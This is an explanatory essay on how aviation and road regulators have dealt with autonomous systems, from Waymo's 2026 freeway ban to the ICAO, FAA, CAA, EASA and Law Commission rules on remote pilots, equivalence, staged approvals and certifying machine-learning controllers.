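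Deaths are much rarer. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so average driving would lead to about three deaths in 270 million miles. With no deaths over that distance, Waymo could only just show, at 95 percent confidence, that its rate was below the average. With two deaths, its rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles. To show that deaths had fallen by 82 percent as well, the company would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without one. The national average also includes country roads and motorways, so it is a poor comparison for a city taxi.

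On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

California had narrowed the permission to fit the evidence. A good record over 270 million miles is little evidence of how the cars handle freeway closures if they seldom met one, and a failure at a closure is only a limited reason to stop a taxi in a quiet street. The partial ban also let the state avoid choosing between ignoring the incidents and stopping the whole fleet.

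Driving more ordinary miles would be a slow way for Waymo to return to freeways. If its cars handled 300 varied and realistic closures without a mistake, the company could show that they fail at fewer than about one in 100. But if it fixes the fault by updating software the cars also use in cities, it will have to show that the update has not made them drive worse there.

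## How aviation regulators handled autonomy before deep learning

Aviation authorities have long restricted where aircraft without a pilot may fly, as California did with Waymo's taxis when it took them off freeways but left them on city streets. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind international aviation law, barred any aircraft "flown without a pilot" from another country's territory without that country's special permission.

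When drones came into civil use, authorities had no accepted way to examine software that makes a pilot's decisions, and they mostly avoided examining it. They required a person who could take over, compared the drone with a crewed aircraft, approved operations one at a time, or allowed software only to advise. Much of that policy is still in place.

### Someone who can intervene

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, formed a study group on unmanned aircraft in 2007. According to ICAO, the group concluded in September 2009 that only unmanned aircraft with a remote pilot could fly among crewed aircraft in ordinary airspace, and narrowed its work to those.

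In Circular 328, published in March 2011 and reprinted in ICAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2021), ICAO expected only remotely piloted aircraft to be "able to integrate into the international civil aviation system" for the foreseeable future. Fully autonomous operations were "not being considered in this effort". ICAO reasoned that an aircraft needs a remote pilot to deal safely and predictably with other aircraft and air traffic control. Countries could still let autonomous aircraft fly in segregated airspace, which is reserved for particular users, but ICAO did not count that as integration.

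The FAA's *Integration of Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) in the National Airspace System* (2013), a roadmap for bringing drones into American airspace, set this condition for all drones except small ones flown within sight of their crew: "Autonomous operations are not permitted." A footnote defines an autonomous operation as one whose design "precludes any person from affecting the normal operations of the aircraft". The condition therefore did not rule out software that makes decisions, as long as the pilot could override it.

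British law makes the same distinction, defining an operation as autonomous if the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, quotes this definition in its consultation *Aviation Autonomy* (2024).

Under this legal definition, a drone that has no radio and follows a fixed route by timer is autonomous, even though it makes no real decisions. A drone that uses a neural network to choose its own route and landing site is remotely piloted if somebody on the ground is watching and could redirect it. The definition works well for identifying who is responsible for a flight, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about how hard the software will be to certify.

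British guidance leaves a gap when the radio link fails. It does not count a pre-programmed response, such as flying home, as an autonomous operation. But flying home may take the drone through a storm, and nobody can correct its course while the link is down. The FAA's condition left a similar gap, because it required the pilot to have override authority only during "normal" operations.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority required every unmanned aircraft to be under the command of a remote pilot, whatever its level of autonomy. Its *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2015), known as CAP 722, explains that civil aviation standards have always relied on a skilled person who could "take direct control within a few seconds".

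The CAA did accept that an aircraft's own systems might need authority to take control to avoid a collision, because delays in the radio link might leave the pilot without time to react. Two aircraft closing at 300 knots cover about 500 feet every second, which is the separation that the Liverpool researchers treated as safe.

### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

A rule that someone must be able to intervene works only if that person is paying attention. In 2013 the FAA limited each pilot to one aircraft. Two years later the CAA was willing to consider several per pilot if the applicant had addressed human factors, such as how information is displayed.

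Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, and each needs help for three minutes once in ten hours. While the supervisor is helping one drone, the chance that another will need help is about 9 percent. That might be tolerable if the problems were independent. But a storm could cause trouble for all 20 at once, and although the supervisor could help any one of them, they couldn't help them all.

The Law Commission's final report, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), found no specific law against one person piloting several aircraft at once outside the lowest-risk category. It recommended making the permission explicit if the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) decides to authorise such flights, and letting the CAA set the number of aircraft case by case.

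Some of those the Commission consulted expected a new job of "flight supervisor", overseeing many aircraft and intervening only in exceptional cases. The Commission replied that anyone able to intervene already counts as a remote pilot, and recommended keeping the current definition.

That keeps responsibility clear, but it fits some kinds of automation badly. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, grades automation from 0 to 5. At level 4, the machine alerts a person when something goes wrong, and the person doesn't have to watch in real time. The British definition of a remote pilot, however, describes someone who monitors the course of an automatic flight. A level 4 supervisor would be legally responsible for a danger that the software failed to report and that the supervisor had no reason to look for.

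ICAO now lists three requirements for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft: a remote pilot licence, a certificate of airworthiness and an operator certificate. The new airworthiness and operating standards were due to apply from 26 November 2026. According to the trade site Unmanned Airspace, ICAO was still finalising provisions on avoiding other traffic, the radio link and the use of airports.

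### A different line for weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, on autonomy in weapon systems, called a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator could override it. In civil aviation, by contrast, a drone that an operator can override counts as "remotely piloted".

The military definition is closer to the engineering problem because it depends on which decisions the software makes. The directive allowed such weapons but required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required senior officials to review some weapons before development and again before use. The department kept the phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023. The word "appropriate" gives commanders flexibility, but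 testers can't check whether a weapon meets the requirement until someone decides what the word means for that weapon.

The directive also calls for further testing when a weapon's operating states change. A weapon that kept learning in service could therefore need repeated testing.

### As safe as a crewed aircraft

The CAA used equivalence to decide how good the aircraft itself had to be, which requiring a person to be in charge had left open. Webster and colleagues condensed equivalence into the three tests they worked from. The 2015 edition of CAP 722 gives the details.

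| Test | What the CAA expected | Why it is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| As safe | No greater hazard to people or property than crewed aircraft "of equivalent class or category" | Many drones have no crewed equivalent |
| Equivalent behaviour | Follow the same rules and handle the same range of emergencies | Nobody has a complete list of what pilots handle |
| Transparent to others | Obey controllers "in the same way and within the same timeframe" as a pilot | Some instructions assume that a pilot is looking out of the window |

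The first test compares how often a drone and a crewed aircraft would injure people on the ground. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crewed survey aeroplane crashes once in 100,000 hours and one crash in 100 hurts someone on the ground, which gives one injury in 10 million hours. A cheap drone crashes once in 1,000 hours, but over farmland only one crash in 10,000 hurts anyone. The drone is then just as safe for people below, though it crashes a hundred times as often. Over a town, where one crash in 50 might hurt someone, the drone's injury rate would be 200 times the rate calculated for the aeroplane. The comparison can therefore support approval of a particular operation, but it is weak evidence of the aircraft's safety in general.

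A manufacturer told to make software match a pilot's decisions has no figure to aim for. Accident records show how often pilots failed, but seldom how often they prevented an accident that then went unreported, and the FAA does not ask for estimates of crew error.

Transparency was difficult for the more practical reason that some instructions relied on a pilot's eyesight. One of the CAA's examples was an instruction to confirm that another aircraft is in sight. A drone might detect that aircraft on radar at twice the distance a pilot could see it, but somebody would still have to decide whether radar detection counts as having it in sight. In 2013 the FAA reported that drones could not comply when controllers asked them to keep clear of other traffic by sight.

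The tests can also conflict. Software that never tires might prevent half of all collisions but handle one rare emergency worse than a pilot would. It would be safer overall but would not behave equivalently. A safety case at least lets the developer argue that the overall gain in safety justifies the worse handling of that emergency.

The CAA warned that remote pilots perceive risk differently from pilots on board because they lack the physical sensations of flight and "the sense of a shared fate with the vehicle". Pilot licensing relies on the pilot's wish to live, but a remote pilot is not in danger when the drone crashes.

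Even so, the principle of equivalence has lasted. The CAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2024) requires "at least the same safety and operational standards as manned aircraft" for the same type of operation in the same airspace. It gives more weight to where the aircraft flies than the 2015 edition did, and requires more proof where other people face more risk. CAA (2024) lists this edition as current.

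In 2026 the Law Commission still treated an equivalent level of safety as the central principle for bringing autonomous aircraft into shared airspace. It called this "a high bar" that would take practical experience and a great deal of operational data to reach. The principle has probably survived because it protects other people in the air and on the ground without favouring any technology. It sets a goal, but developers still need a method of showing that their aircraft meet it.

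### Approving one operation at a time

Webster and colleagues wrote in 2014 that manufacturers wanted settled rules before investing in autonomous aircraft, while regulators hesitated to write rules for aircraft that nobody yet flew routinely. Individual approvals were one way to break this deadlock.

In the United States, public bodies could fly drones under a certificate of authorisation, and companies could apply for an experimental certificate. Both came with restrictions. The FAA's 2013 roadmap made them the first of three steps:

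1. Existing designs fly under strict limits, so that the FAA and the operators learn how reliable they are.
2. The FAA develops standards for particular uses and grants type certificates with limits on the operation.
3. The FAA certifies designs that can fly routinely among other traffic.

This is close to the staged licences that the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed three years later, and has the same weakness. Flying a drone for 10,000 hours in empty airspace gives good evidence about its engine and radio but very little about how it avoids other aircraft, because there were none nearby.

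Britain's 2015 guidance required more documentation for riskier drone flights. The operator of a simple, light drone in open country had to show little more than the pilot's competence and, in some cases, an operations manual. For flights over built-up areas, the operator had to submit an operating safety case in three volumes, covering the operation, the aircraft's systems and a safety assessment. The most complex cases, including swarms, might need a type certificate. In April 2025 the CAA introduced a standard risk assessment, UK SORA, which the Law Commission says has generally made this kind of approval easier to get.

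Conventional aircraft with one unusual feature go through a similar process on a smaller scale. When the rules don't cover a feature, the FAA uses an issue paper to record the problem and the agreed way of dealing with it. EASA uses certification review items for the same purpose. This lets a company proceed without waiting years for a new rule, but the agreement applies only to that project, and competitors usually can't read it. A second company with a similar controller may have to settle the same questions with the regulator again. This is a serious handicap because, as Jacklin complained, assessors had no certified example to compare with.

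EASA published a general policy on certifying unmanned aircraft in August 2009. ICAO's circular describes it as "an interim solution" and a first step towards full rules.

Interim arrangements have lasted. In 2024 the Law Commission knew of no certified unmanned aircraft in Britain. In its 2026 report, the Commission explains that certification was impossible because there were no technical standards for judging whether such an aircraft was airworthy. The law applied the "applicable" parts of three existing regulations, but nobody had settled which parts those were. The Commission expects the new ICAO standards to fill this gap for aircraft with a remote pilot.

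Britain is moving from segregated airspace to Temporary Reserved Areas, where drones can fly beyond their pilots' sight while air traffic services manage the entry of other aircraft. These areas are meant to produce evidence that segregated airspace couldn't, because drones will sometimes share them with other aircraft.

### Software as an adviser

Another way to avoid certifying software as a pilot is to have it only advise the crew, who make the decisions. Expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists, could be used this way. The FAA covered them in a handbook chapter in 1994.

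Having pilots check the software's recommendations reduces the risk, but by less than it may seem. Suppose a program that recommends diversion airports is wrong once in 100 diversions, and pilots catch nine mistakes out of ten. A bad recommendation then gets through once in 1,000 diversions. If years of good advice make the pilots less careful and they catch only half the mistakes, one gets through in every 200 diversions, which is five times as often, even though the software hasn't changed.

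The usual safety analysis relies on the crew to respond to recognisable warnings. It doesn't handle bad advice well, because bad advice comes with no warning and looks just like good advice.

EASA bases its approach to AI on the same progression from advice to control. Its 2023 roadmap, as summarised in the Law Commission's consultation, has six levels. The examples here involve hypothetical software that helps land an aircraft after its engine fails.

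| EASA level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what a person can perceive | Marks flat fields on the pilot's display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Ranks the three best fields |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person | Flies the approach to the field the pilot chose |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person | Questions the pilot's choice and proposes another |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Picks a field and lands unless the pilot objects |
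| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Does the same after the radio link has failed |

In February 2023 EASA published a first set of objectives for applicants at levels 1 and 2. It expected to divide level 3 further to make room for fully autonomous flight. Starting with systems that advise pilots is sensible, because mistakes are easier to catch and engineers can collect evidence from them. But evidence that a program ranks landing fields well for a pilot is only part of what it would need to land alone, and some of its success may have come from pilots who ignored its advice.

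### What the CAA made of learning

The CAA considered whether a system could learn in flight before deep learning reached the cockpit. Its 2015 guidance began with determinism. The CAA interpreted the European counterpart of section 25.1309 as requiring every system to "respond in the same way to the same set of data", and concluded from this that no existing unmanned aircraft system was autonomous in the dictionary sense of being free from external control.

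It doesn't follow that deterministic systems can't be autonomous, because a deterministic route planner can still run without supervision. The guidance's glossary also had a second definition of autonomy, based on pilot intervention, under which a deterministic drone could be autonomous.

The determinism rule is also ambiguous for systems that learn, because the CAA did not say whether "data" includes the learned state or only the sensor readings. Two copies of the one-gain controller with different learned gains respond differently to the same pitch error, so the controller complies with the rule only if the learned state counts as data.

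The CAA accepted that learning systems could have a place in unmanned aircraft, but the ordinary safety requirements would still apply, so "it may not be possible to use these systems to their full potential". It expected them to be more prone to emergent behaviour and wanted a very detailed evaluation. It noted that no regulation specifically prohibited non-deterministic systems, though the industry would first have to deal with the safety questions they raised. An applicant in 2015 could therefore propose a learning controller but had no agreed way to show that it was safe. The FAA-funded study of adaptive controllers reached much the same conclusion a year later.

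### Turning a pilot's duties into requirements

British law no longer requires a remote pilot for every flight. Regulations from 2019 allow autonomous operations if the CAA authorises or certifies them. However, the operator must assign the remote pilot's duties to somebody, even though nobody can carry them out during an autonomous flight.

The Law Commission examined this problem in a review requested by the Department for Transport and the CAA. Its report came out on 20 May 2026, according to the Law Commission's project page, *Aviation autonomy*. The report recommends instead requiring the operator to use an aircraft designed to fulfil the duties itself.

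This is a sensible change, but it turns rules written for people into requirements for machines. One duty is to "avoid any risk of collision with any crewed aircraft", and another is to end a flight if continuing it may pose a risk to people, animals, property or the environment. A human pilot applies these duties with common sense, but read literally they would keep a drone on the ground, since every flight poses some risk. To design and test the aircraft, engineers need a figure, such as the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures, or at least a description of the situations the aircraft must handle. The Commission leaves such technical detail to the CAA.

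The Commission found the same difficulty in the rules of the air. Some translate easily into software, but many depend on human judgement, the pilot's discretion or spoken communication, which it considers incompatible with fully autonomous flight. The Liverpool researchers had encountered this problem when they tried to write three of the rules as formulas. The Commission recommends a forum where regulators, industry and other airspace users can work out how the rules should change.

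The Commission thinks most of the remote pilot's responsibilities should pass to the operator, but it made no formal recommendation because too much about autonomous flights is still unknown. Existing law makes airlines and aircraft owners pay for many injuries even when they were not at fault, so an injured passenger or bystander would seldom need to prove which line of code or network weight caused the accident.

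The Commission found the existing certification framework good enough for less advanced AI, provided that the CAA adjusts the technical standards and accepted methods as needed. More advanced AI might require changes to the framework itself, but the Commission thought it too early to recommend any because it did not expect approvals of such AI "for at least a decade". That forecast is about approvals. Software could become capable of the work much sooner, in which case Britain may have aircraft that use it before it has rules for certifying them.

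None of this is law yet. The government's first response was due by 20 November 2026, six months after publication, and its full response is due by May 2027.

### What was in force at the end of 2026

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Its most useful distinction is between "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA plans to treat the two separately and to proceed in small steps. The roadmap describes the agency's intentions but does not give manufacturers a method of compliance.

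EASA's guidance for levels 1 and 2 sets objectives for the training data, the training process and the finished model, but it covers only models that the developer freezes before approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal provisions on trustworthy AI and opened them to public comment.

Both authorities look to industry for the technical standard. SAE International, an American engineering association, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first task was to find out why the existing standards were inadequate. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes the resulting report as a gap analysis and a list of concerns to resolve before anyone can write a means of compliance.

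The standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The title has also narrowed, from a "process standard" for products "implementing AI" in the consultation to "considerations" for equipment implemented with machine learning. The group plans a separate report on the gaps that remain for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, with a target of June 2027. Such software need not keep learning in service, since a developer can train a controller in a simulator and freeze it before the first flight. No document on the group's list is devoted to systems that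 do keep learning in service.

The page also describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. This is usually wrong for a frozen network, and it repeats the confusion in the CAA's 2015 guidance. If the final standard treats repeatability as the main problem, developers may spend effort proving it instead of establishing the missing link between the weights and the requirements.

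| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|
| CAP 722 | Current British guidance, in its April 2024 edition | The 2015 edition discouraged it without banning it |
| FAA roadmap for AI | Published plan with no binding force | Separated from fixed models, with no method yet |
| EASA guidance on AI | Published guidance, followed by a formal proposal in November 2025 | Outside the scope of the guidance |
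| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | No listed document devoted to it |
| Law Commission report | Recommendations to the government | No specific recommendation |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Revised in January 2023 | New operating states need further testing |

If ARP6983/ED-324 is published, an authority will still have to recognise it before manufacturers can rely on it. The FAA took more than a year to recognise DO-178C. Until ARP6983/ED-324 is recognised, a manufacturer with a frozen network can negotiate its own terms, using the drafts and EASA's guidance as a starting point.

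None of the civil documents forbids a controller that keeps learning, but none offers an accepted way to certify one. In *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, NASA researchers Morris and Brat (2025) took a similar view of autonomous and AI-enabled systems generally. Traditional software has an established path to certification, though it is slow and expensive, but they thought it unclear whether these systems have one. They proposed modifying the existing industry standards for aircraft development and safety assessment, in consultation with the FAA.
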